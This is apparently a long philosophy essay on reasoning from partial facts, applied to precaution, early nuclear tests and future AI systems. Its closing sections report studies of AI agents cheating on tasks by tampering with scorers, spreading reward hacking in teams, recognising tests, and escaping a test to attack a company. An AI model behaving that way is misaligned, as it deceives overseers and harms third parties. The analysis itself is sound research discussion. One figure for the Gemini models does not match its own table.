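People can easily pick partial facts to suit a conclusion. Someone who thinks rock art records trances can cite the San, and someone who thinks it taught people to hunt can point out that many of the animals were prey. Both facts may be true, so Norton's requirement that a warranting fact be true does not exclude either. One safeguard is to include every relevant fact we know, including those that favour the other side. Another is Wylie's idea of vertical independence, that the theory archaeologists use to interpret the evidence should not depend on the hypothesis they are testing. If they classify a zigzag as a trance image because they already believe the painters were shamans, they can't then count it as evidence for shamans.

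Even an honest selection may contain facts that support opposite conclusions. Suppose the buyer learns that Bob's car is newer than John's but in worse condition. If the buyer knows only the direction of each effect, he can't infer which car is worth more. Knowing the size of each effect helps, but doesn't always settle the question. If the newer year adds 20% and the worse condition takes off between 10% and 50%, Bob's car is worth between $2,100 and $3,780, which could still be more or less than John's. The buyer should give that range, because choosing whichever fact seems more striking would be a guess.

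Missing factors are the most serious problem, because they can reverse a result. The general's plan works only if the defenders stay inside the fortress. If they can march out and meet each small group in turn, dividing the army may lose a battle that the whole army would have won. Nothing about the tumour corresponds to this, so a general who learned the plan from a doctor would have no warning. Even lists of well-known factors can be incomplete. Bartha's version of the used-car example includes mileage, colour and accident history, none of which Davies and Russell had listed, though "condition" might cover some. An omitted factor can also take a result far outside the expected range, as happened in the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo.

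A localist can reply that all induction runs this risk. Curie's inference about radium chloride did too, but she knew what could make it fail, and mineralogists had long experience of how often that happened. Someone relying on a partial fact may not know what could go wrong or how often it does. The reply succeeds only if we know something about the omitted factors, such as a limit on how much they can matter.

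### A test for partial facts

The car and the tumour suggest a way to find out whether a partial fact licenses any conclusion at all:

1. State the conclusion exactly.
2. Fill in everything unknown in the way least favourable to the conclusion that the known facts allow.
3. If the conclusion still holds, accept it.
4. If it does not, look for a fact which shows that such unfavourable cases are rare. If there is one, accept the conclusion with some inductive risk.
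5. If there is no such fact, weaken the conclusion and start again. If it has to become so weak that it adds nothing to what we already knew, the partial fact licenses nothing.

Step 4 requires a fact about the domain. Counting the favourable and unfavourable possibilities is not enough, as with the untried device.

The likeness between the siege and the tumour fails the test on its own. The conclusion that dividing the dose will spare healthy tissue is false if damage grows more slowly than force, and the likeness gives us no reason to think this is rare. We could weaken the conclusion to say that dividing the dose might help, but we knew that without the analogy. Once we know that damage grows faster than force and that the rays take separate paths, the original conclusion passes at step 3.

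The patterns in the European caves are an intermediate case. The conclusion that the painters were recording trances is false if they painted the dots and zigzags as decoration, as people often do. The weaker conclusion that trance is one possible source of these patterns still holds. It adds to what we knew because it gives archaeologists a reason to search the caves for other traces of trance, such as musical instruments or the remains of drugs.

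## Does precautionary reasoning avoid the need for background facts?

People may have to act even when the known facts support no useful conclusion. Perhaps they can guard against the worst outcome without predicting what will happen. If so, a localist could admit that the theory gives little guidance in such cases, but add that people can take precautions without induction.

Precaution entered environmental policy partly because of cases like asbestos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes how regulators often disregarded possible harms because nobody had proved a causal link. By the time scientists had connected asbestos with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective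 measures.

There are many precautionary principles, but most of them have the same parts:

- a harm condition, which specifies how bad the feared outcome must be
- a knowledge condition, which specifies how well supported the threat must be before the principle applies
- a remedy, such as banning the activity, postponing it or studying it further

Knowledge conditions vary widely. A review of Daniel Steel's book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* gives examples of a demanding condition, which requires precedents indicating that a technology causes the harm, and a very weak one, which requires only that nobody has proved beyond reasonable doubt that the technology does not cause it.

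### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Suppose a town can install a new system for treating its drinking water. The town gains 10 units of whatever it values if the system is benign and loses 1,000 if it is harmful.

| | System benign | System harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −1,000 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

The usual method is to compare expected values, which we get by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the chance of harm is *p*, the expected value of proceeding is 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 10 − 1,010*p*. Waiting is better once *p* passes 10/1,010, or about 1%, so the town doesn't need an exact figure. If at least one in twenty systems of this type has proved harmful, and nothing sets the new one apart, the town should wait. But if no fact warrants any probability, the town cannot calculate an expected value.

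The maximin rule requires no probabilities. We choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the town should wait, because 0 is better than −1,000.

As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. If the possible gain were ten million instead of 10, the town would still have to wait, although proceeding would now have the higher expected value unless the chance of harm exceeded about 99.99%. In a paper of 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricted maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

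- Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic possibilities.

Gardiner calls the result a core precautionary principle. He thinks it fits both everyday decisions, such as buying insurance, and standard environmental cases, such as climate change. *There is no core to precaution* argues instead that no single rule can capture the many ways people take precautions.

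Even when a case appears to meet Gardiner's conditions, the table may contain hidden assumptions. The zeros in its bottom row imply that nothing bad will happen if the town waits, which is a claim about the old water supply. But that supply might become contaminated, in which case the new system, if benign, would prevent the resulting deaths.

| | New system benign, old supply safe | New system harmful, old supply safe | New system benign, old supply contaminated |
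|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −1,000 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

Both options now have a worst outcome of −1,000, so maximin ranks them equally, and the town has to compare how likely the two dangers are. Proceeding has the higher expected value if contamination is at least as likely as harm from the new system, and waiting does if harm from the new system is more likely by at least one percentage point. To compare these probabilities, the town needs to know something about its pipes and the new system.

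Other rules that do without probabilities can lead to different choices from maximin. Minimax regret compares each outcome with the best one we could have had in the same circumstances, and selects the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying. Some experts think that iron acetate would save it, others that it will recover anyway, and others that it will die whatever anyone does. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the harm that iron acetate would do to animals as −5. The worst outcome is −17 if we add iron acetate and −12 if we do not, so by maximin we should do nothing. But if iron acetate would have worked, doing nothing leaves us 7 worse off than we could have been, while adding it never leaves us more than 5 worse off. By minimax regret we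 should add it. Hansson prefers maximin as a rule of precaution. Both rules use the same facts and the same values for each outcome, so facts about the lake cannot settle which rule to follow.

### Steel's demand for proportion

The two dangers in the second table illustrate a common objection to precaution. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulating an activity and leaving it alone both carry some risk.

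Steel's precautionary principle includes a safeguard against this. It starts from the general requirement that uncertainty not be a reason for inaction when threats are serious. A specific version of the principle then combines a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy, which must be in proportion to one another. Steel divides proportion into consistency, which means that a version must not recommend against its own remedy, and efficiency, which means that we should choose the least costly remedy that a version can consistently recommend. To find a suitable version, we set a safety target, count failure to meet it as the harm, and adopt the least demanding knowledge condition that we can apply consistently.

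Suppose the town rejects any option that nobody has proved harmless. Then it should neither install the new system nor keep the old supply, because nobody has proved either one harmless. This rule is inconsistent, so the town has to adopt a more demanding condition for rejecting an option, for example that scientists know a way in which it could poison people. If they know of one only for the new system, the town should wait. If they know of one only for the old supply, because a factory upstream has leaked solvent, the town should install the new system.

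To apply the precautionary principle consistently, we must therefore make the knowledge condition more demanding until the available facts let us distinguish between the dangers. A weak condition may be enough when only one option carries a serious threat, but when every option does, the principle gives no guidance until we learn something about the domain.

Defenders of precaution reply to Sunstein that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom balanced. Steel supports this with historical cases. He finds many in which delay led to serious and lasting harm, while most supposed examples of excessive precaution involved little or no regulation. One such example was a warning label on American products containing saccharin.

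This argument is itself an induction, from past technologies to the next one, and a localist will ask what warrants it. Steel answers that political pressures and gaps in information make delay more likely than overreaction when an influential party stands to make a short-term gain and the harms are uncertain or distant. This is a fact about regulation, so people can know it even when they know very little about the technology. It supports a general bias towards precaution under those political conditions, but provides no evidence that a particular new product is dangerous.

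### Possible, or merely not ruled out?

The question of background facts is hardest to avoid in the knowledge condition. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars who disagree about much else all seem to accept that precaution requires "a realistic possibility, rather than a far-fetched fantasy". This raises the question of how to tell whether a possibility is realistic.

The philosopher Gregor Betz distinguishes showing that something is possible from failing to rule it out. To show that the new system could poison people, a chemist needs facts, such as that a similar system did so or that a particular reaction would release lead from the pipes. Failing to rule something out requires no facts and is easiest for those who know least. Someone who has never studied chemistry, for example, cannot rule out that the system will turn the water into acid.

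If failing to rule out a threat were enough to satisfy the knowledge condition, precaution would avoid the need for background facts, but the least informed people would then have to count the most things as threats. They would also be unable to rule out disasters that might follow from each remedy. If we act only on threats that someone has shown to be possible, however, we may miss a new kind of harm. Asbestos, for example, was damaging lungs before anyone had shown that it could.

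David Resnik recommends reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks scientific arguments for plausibility can draw on precedent, analogy, simplicity and explanatory power, among other things. Norton holds that these considerations carry weight only when facts about the domain support them.

However, precautionary reasoning needs less support from background facts, because they only have to establish which outcomes are possible. For example, a reaction that could release lead shows that poisoning is possible, but not how probable it is. For Norton's dome, the physics determines which outcomes are possible but gives no probabilities for when the mass will slide. Someone who would suffer badly if it slid could therefore apply maximin, because the physics fully warrants every possibility they would consider.

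### Hansson's tests for mere possibilities

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, examines arguments based only on a possibility, in which someone concludes that we should not do something because it *can* lead to a bad result, or that we should do it because it can lead to a good one. He was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small devices, when nobody knew whether most of the devices under discussion would ever work.

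Hansson thinks such arguments are sometimes good. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it might be loaded. Hansson holds that the visitor should heed the warning even though there is "no reason at all" to believe the pistol is loaded.

The example is persuasive, but the visitor has plenty of background facts and lacks evidence only about this particular pistol. He knows, as everyone does, what pistols are for, what a loaded one can do to a person's head, and that people have died because they wrongly thought a gun was empty. He also knows that he loses nothing by putting the pistol down.

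Hansson contrasts the pistol with tiny devices that might carry drugs to a diseased organ. They may turn out to have severe toxic effects that appear only after years of use, but they may also cure diseases better than existing treatments do. More generally, he warns that people can invent an unlimited number of mere possibilities. Almost any action might provoke a quarrel that ends in a war. He therefore proposes two tests:

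- In the test of alternative effects, we ask whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. An implant that could control a person's behaviour might also help a disabled person to regain control of their limbs.
- In the test of alternative causes, we ask whether the feared effect is just as plausible without the action. Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might almost any useful technology that received the money instead.

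If an argument fails either test, the possibility alone gives us no reason to prefer one choice to another. The tests also apply to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology might provide a cheap way to remove salt from seawater, but until someone can outline how, that possibility gives us no reason to prefer it to biotechnology, which might do the same.

The tests require very few facts, because Hansson counts two possibilities as equally plausible when we cannot tell which is more plausible. This is a sensible way to stop people from relying on whichever possibility they thought of first, but it also means that an argument may fail only because we know so little. Suppose the toxic effects of the drug carriers are in fact far more likely than the cures. Until somebody finds evidence of this, the possible cures cancel out the possible toxic effects. To rescue the argument, its supporters would have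 to find a mechanism or a precedent that makes the danger more credible than the benefit, so they need background facts again.

### Stefánsson's criticism and the replies to it

Some critics argue that precautionary principles are incoherent even when the facts are clear enough to apply them. Martin Peterson made such an argument in 2006, and Stefánsson strengthened it in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018).

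Most defenders of precaution accept that a large enough ordinary benefit can make up for some increases in the risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson gives the example of research on artificial intelligence, which most people accept for benefits such as safer traffic, even though they know that some scholars fear a catastrophe. Suppose that a benefit can make up for an increase of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of catastrophe, but that we must always avoid an increase of a full point. We start with one policy and change it ten times, each time adding a tenth of a point of risk and a large enough benefit to make up for it. Each new policy is at least as good as the one before, so the last should be at least as good as the first. But the last is a full point riskier, so the precautionary principle requires us to prefer the first.

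We can avoid this contradiction by limiting the total chance of catastrophe instead of limiting increases in it. Suppose the limit is 1%, and each of ten new farm chemicals has an independent 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each is acceptable by itself, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3%. A regulator who approves all ten one at a time will break the rule. Stefánsson argues that, to be safe, the regulator would have to jointly assess every chemical that anyone will ever submit. Keeping a running total of the risks would avoid this, but approval would then depend on which manufacturer applied first.

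Stefánsson's proofs do not need numerical probabilities, but they do assume that we can compare how likely a catastrophe is under different policies. They therefore don't count against precaution where nobody can make such comparisons. A defender could limit the principle to these cases, although Stefánsson thinks we are almost never so ignorant. Limited this way, the principle would also apply to few cases, because we would have to know that a catastrophe is a realistic possibility while having no idea which policy makes it more likely.

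Steel objected to Peterson's argument on the grounds that people who can only sort outcomes into rough classes, such as "good" and "catastrophic", cannot say which benefit would exactly balance a given increase in risk. Stefánsson answers that his own proof needs only a benefit large enough to at least balance the increase. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, also defended precaution against Peterson. He thinks the trade-offs and the principle express conflicting views, so a defender of precaution has no reason to accept both.

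Paul Bartha, the critic of Norton's account of analogy, later defended this idea and developed it into a formal theory, first with C. Tyler DesRoches and then with Steel in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023). On their lexical model, we first choose the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe, and consider ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. The model avoids the contradiction because no benefit can make up for a greater chance of catastrophe.

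In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (2024), Stefánsson replies that this gives tiny differences enormous importance. In 2008 some critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, would create a black hole and destroy humanity. Their argument was almost certainly mistaken, but he thinks nobody could be 100% certain of that. The lexical model therefore implies that CERN should have abandoned the experiment, whatever its benefits. If we ignore risks below some precise limit, one more dissenting professor could push the risk over it and reverse the decision. A vague limit would prevent sudden reversals, but would either allow us to prefer policies in a circle or leave us with no permissible choice.

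Defenders can reply that the model is meant for practical use. Steel and Bartha think it may be a good enough approximation, and may lead to better decisions than a method that requires precise probabilities nobody has. Stefánsson grants that people who use the model might do better than those who try to calculate expected values, even in some extremely important decisions.

CERN relied on a background fact rather than a decision rule to settle the matter. Its safety review, which Stefánsson quotes, argued that natural collisions of the same kind have happened many times in the history of the earth and of other bodies in space. If such collisions have occurred for billions of years and the earth is still here, the collider is very unlikely to destroy it. The argument depends on the two kinds of collision being alike in the relevant respects, which physicists could investigate. Even to apply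 the lexical model, they would have needed some such fact to judge whether running the collider was riskier than leaving it off.

### Do the stakes change how much evidence is enough?

Advocates of precaution often say we should demand less evidence of a danger when the danger is great. This advice may seem to conflict with Norton's view that values affect what we should do but not how strongly the evidence supports a claim.

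The first decision table suggests how both can be right. Suppose the evidence warrants a 5% chance that the new system is harmful. With a possible loss of 1,000, the town should proceed only if the chance is below about 1%, so it should wait. If the possible loss were only 10, the town could proceed at any chance below 50%. The limit depends on the size of the possible loss, but the chance of harm is 5% in both cases.

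In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot leave such limits to others. His argument, now called the argument from inductive risk, is that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

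If accepting a hypothesis means being ready to act on it, Norton can agree with all of this, because Rudner's example concerns how much support is enough and Norton's claim is only about how much the evidence provides. A scientist could also avoid deciding how much is enough by reporting only the strength of the evidence. Rudner anticipated this suggestion and replied that the scientist would still have to accept that the reported degree of support is correct, which is again a decision on incomplete evidence.

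Heather Douglas has extended the argument to earlier stages of research. When pathologists study whether a chemical gives rats cancer, they have to decide whether each tissue slide shows a tumour, and some slides are borderline. If they count the borderline slides as tumours, they will raise more false alarms about the chemical, but if they don't, they are more likely to miss a real danger. Douglas holds that they should consider the consequences of both mistakes.

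A localist can answer that the pathologists' choice does not change what is on the slides, or what the slides support. But a regulator who reads only the final count cannot identify the doubtful cases. The choice therefore affects what the regulator can know, even though it does not affect what the slides support. The pathologists could reduce this problem by reporting the borderline slides separately.

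Some proposals go further and would have regulators give extra weight to evidence of harm when forming their beliefs. Critics object that this would distort those beliefs over time. Toxicologists can be cautious without changing their beliefs. They set a limit for people by dividing a dose that animals tolerate, usually by 100, so a tolerated dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight gives a limit of 0.5. They don't have to believe that people are 100 times as sensitive as the animals. But the limit protects people only if they are no more than 100 times as sensitive, and only facts about people and animals can show that.

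### Tests and reversible choices

Some precautions require much less prediction than choosing between proceeding and waiting forever. For example, the town could test the new system first. Suppose the test costs 2 and always reveals whether the system is harmful. The town installs the system only if it passes, so the town ends up with 8 if the system is benign and −2 if it is harmful.

The expected value of testing is 8 − 10*p*, which is better than waiting if the chance of harm is below 80% and better than proceeding without a test if it is above 0.2%. The town can therefore decide to test without knowing whether the chance is 1% or 50%. Minimax regret also favours the test, since testing never leaves the town more than 2 worse off than the best choice would have. Maximin favours waiting, because the worst outcome of waiting is 0 and the worst outcome of testing is −2, and it would reject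 any test that could leave the town even slightly below 0.

But the test has to be reliable. Suppose it never raises a false alarm but misses one harmful system in ten. If the system is harmful, the town loses 2 in nine cases out of ten and 1,002 in the other, an average of 102. Testing is then better than waiting only if the chance of harm is below about 7%. To rely on the test, the town needs to know how often it fails and whether results from a small trial carry over to the full system. These are background facts too, but they are often easier to obtain than facts about the system itself, especially if engineers have used the same test on other systems.

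Reversible choices have a similar advantage. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when we expect to learn more later, an option we can undo has extra value because it lets us use what we learn. A country that leaves a rain forest standing can still cut it down next year, but it can hardly restore the forest after clearing it. The economist Alan Randall recommends remedies that protect people and also produce evidence about the threat. The town could do this by connecting one street to the new system and monitoring the water there.

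Waiting can be irreversible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so a government that delays cutting emissions cannot easily undo the result. A small trial can be irreversible too. The town can disconnect the street at any time, but if the system causes an illness that takes twenty years to appear, the residents will already have drunk the water. Before relying on a trial, the town needs some reason to think that any harm would appear soon enough for stopping to help.

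## What follows for a system that has not yet been built?

A town that doubts its new water system can try it on one street first, but nobody can run such a trial on a system that does not exist. People may still know a great deal about it. A shipyard can predict how much resistance its next ship will meet if it has drawings, but not if it has yet to choose a hull. What a localist can say about an unbuilt system depends on which facts are already settled, who knows them, and what question people are asking. Two nuclear tests show how much the answers can differ.

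### Could the first atomic bomb set fire to the air?

Before the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy and heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might then spread through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton's remark that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run this risk.

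Emil Konopinski worked on the problem at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. According to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller confirmed his result before the test. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in 1946.

Physicists compared the rate at which hot air would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which it would lose energy as radiation. It loses energy this way because fast electrons give off light when they swerve past nuclei, and most of this light escapes. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Physicists could calculate the loss from established theory, but to calculate the gain they needed to know how often two nitrogen nuclei react when they meet, and nobody had measured this.

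The three physicists therefore chose values that exaggerated the danger. Physicists express the chance of a nuclear reaction as a target area, measured in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). The three gave nitrogen a target area of two barns, in effect assuming that nuclei react whenever they touch. The most comparable measurements, for neutrons striking nitrogen, had peaked at about an eighth of a barn. The physicists also assumed that every reaction releases as much energy as the most energetic kind that could help heat the air. They excluded one rarer kind because its energy would escape as gamma rays.

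Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the physicists called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. This is a thin margin, but no bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. By the physicists' figures, doing so would have required the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, and the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a very large volume of hot air, the light would also take more energy from the electrons on its way out, which would increase the losses.

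The physicists thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they could not quite rule out some less simple way for the air to burn. They added that their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more work was highly desirable. According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". In 1991 he remembered a stronger result, saying Konopinski had shown it was "incredibly impossible".

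A localist in 1945 would not have had to suspend judgment about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Following the test for partial facts, the physicists filled in the unknown in the way least favourable to their conclusion, and it still held. Facts about radiation, the composition of air and the size of nuclei warranted the inference, although there had never been a nuclear explosion to generalise from.

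The main inductive risk was the assumption that nuclei have to touch to react, which is not always true. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, note that by 1937 physicists knew that lithium-6, the lighter form of lithium, captures slow neutrons as if its target area were 900 barns, thousands of times the area of the nucleus. This happens because slow neutrons behave like spread-out waves. The assumption was reasonable for nitrogen nuclei because those hot enough to fuse move much too fast for this effect to matter.

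### Why was Castle Bravo so much bigger than expected?

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that used a new kind of fuel at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and the actual yield as 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

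The fuel of the Castle Bravo bomb was a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which turns into tritium when neutrons strike it, and tritium fuses easily. Most of the rest was lithium-7. According to the usual explanation, the designers treated lithium-7 as inert, although fast neutrons make tritium from it too. If so, the case seems to fit localism well, because a single false background assumption spoiled the prediction.

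Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, call this explanation false. When their colleagues ran the laboratory's modern computer codes, they found that lithium-7 had added little to the yield. The Livermore laboratory ran its own codes as a check and got similar results. The explanation was plausible because the designers had known little about lithium-7. A paper published in the month of the test put the target area for one way of making tritium from it at 0.05 barns. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate of 0.325 barns for the whole process, close to the modern value. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the designers had poor data on how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, and they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

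The lithium-7 story is itself an induction without a warrant. People knew that one input and the predicted yield were both wrong, and they inferred that the first error had caused the second. That inference needed a further fact, that the yield depended strongly on lithium-7, and the new calculations indicate that the yield did not.

No localist could have identified the faulty assumption before the test, since specialists still cannot identify it seventy years later. But a localist could have asked what warranted a range as narrow as 6 to 7 megatons. Although the designers had good reason to trust the basic physics, they had never exploded a hydrogen bomb with this fuel, so they had no record of how far off their calculations for it could be.

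The designers also had a harder task than the physicists of 1945, who needed only an upper limit on the energy released and could exaggerate every unknown in the direction that raised the estimate. A predicted yield can be too high or too low, and errors in many inputs can add up. But the upper limit was what mattered for the people downwind. The designers knew how much fuel the bomb contained and could have calculated the yield if all of it burned. Planning for that yield would have been expensive and would still have required a wind forecast, but the designers would not have needed to know how well the fuel would burn.

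### What do people know about future AI systems?

People who worry about more capable AI systems face a less tidy problem. Some of them argue from human evolution or from past technologies, but there are also facts about AI itself. These fall into three groups:

- **Facts about current systems.** Researchers can test these systems directly, and publish new results every month.
- **Facts about how developers will make the next ones.** According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, developers still gain by using more computing power in the initial training. But improvements increasingly come from later steps, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Developers have also announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.
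- **Facts that nobody has.** Some of these exist already, such as why a current model behaves as it does, since its inner workings remain poorly understood. Others depend on choices that nobody has made, including the design of later models, the safeguards around them and the uses people will put them to.

Knowing how developers work does not settle how capable future systems will be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as plausible that progress by 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. But knowing how developers work could still connect current systems with later ones. If the same process produces both, and it explains some behaviour of the current models, then a fact of analogy covers their successors as well. Without such a connection, measurements of today's models are evidence only about those models.

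### Does a measured rate of cheating carry over?

A measurement from December 2026 lets us test how far findings about AI carry over from one system to another. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Each of 20 models went through 25 scenarios several times. The table gives the results for eight of them, some from the tracker and some from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

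| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate, 62.8%, is nearly 80 times the lowest, 0.8%. Chance may explain small differences in the table, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but it cannot explain a gap this large. AI agents resemble wax more than bismuth, because the term "AI agent" covers systems that differ in the property we want to project. The rate for one agent is therefore little evidence of the rate for the next.

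Even a narrower class, such as one developer's models, may not be as uniform as blocks of wax from a single vat. The two GPT-6.2 models have almost the same cheating rate, but the rates for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models run from 8.0% to 19.5%, and an earlier Gemini model has the highest rate of all. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, so anyone who had projected the older model's rate onto the newer one would have greatly overestimated it.

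The newer models in both of these families cheat less, but we would need to know why before projecting that improvement instead. If developers found a general way to discourage cheating, the next models will probably cheat less too. But if they only removed the kinds of cheating they knew how to detect, a more capable model may find others.

The same model can also behave very differently in different surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tested its agents one at a time and then deployed them in teams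 could therefore underestimate their rate of cheating by a factor of more than 20.

Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

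Measured rates of cheating also depend on how researchers look for it. In the condition without the added warnings, Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts, while the US standards agency NIST had found it in 0.3% of its records for the same set of tasks. The two figures are not fully comparable, because one covers only successes and the models differ. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor that can miss cases, so its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as minimum figures.

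### From small tasks to high stakes

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the bolder inference that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake. This inference would be good if cheating came from a general habit that training leaves in a model, but poor if it depended mainly on loopholes in a particular task.

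Some evidence points to a general habit. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Vaid also found that a bad example has a lasting effect. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. Cheating on a test can also do real harm outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. None of these findings gives a rate of cheating for high-stakes settings, and the evidence on surroundings suggests that there is no single rate.

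William Peden's argument about the dome does not apply easily here. He treated a large sample as typical of its population unless there is a reason to doubt it. Gray Swan's sample has only 20 models, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is typical. Developers will make later models differently, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If an agent behaves well because it recognises a test, its behaviour in that test is not a fair sample of how it behaves in general.

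We can use the test for partial facts to see what we can still conclude. The claim that a developer's next model will cheat in fewer than 5% of runs fails the test, because the known facts allow a much higher rate and none of them shows that a high rate would be rare. But we can conclude, with some inductive risk, that successors trained in the same way as current models may well learn to cheat unless someone prevents it. Developers train many models by rewarding them for success, often as measured by an automatic check. If the check has a loophole, the training rewards models for using it, and this applies to any model trained by that method.

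That modest conclusion still gives developers a reason to test each new model instead of relying on the last one's results, and to test agents in groups if they will work in groups. Developers who assume that a new model resembles its predecessor still need evidence for that assumption, which they can often get within weeks by running the tests again on the new model.

The conclusion doesn't show how much damage a future model could do. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the AI Security Institute's warning that the harm could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays the same. Going from cheating to a catastrophe is an even larger step. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would be no guide, because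 people are worried about future technology, not current AI. Nobody has a fact about this step comparable to the physicists' upper limit on reactions in air.

### Are probabilities of catastrophe good enough for policy?

Governments have to decide what to do in the meantime, and some people offer them probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can justify these numbers to a sceptic. They consider three ways to try:

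1. **From past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For human extinction caused by AI, there is no suitable class of past cases.
2. **From a theory.** Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can model how the frequency falls as the size grows. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of these.
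3. **From a forecaster's judgment.** In a tournament that began in 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters. Months of debate changed few minds.

A good track record does not solve the problem. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one standard way of scoring forecasts, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every rare danger a thousandfold without the scores revealing it.

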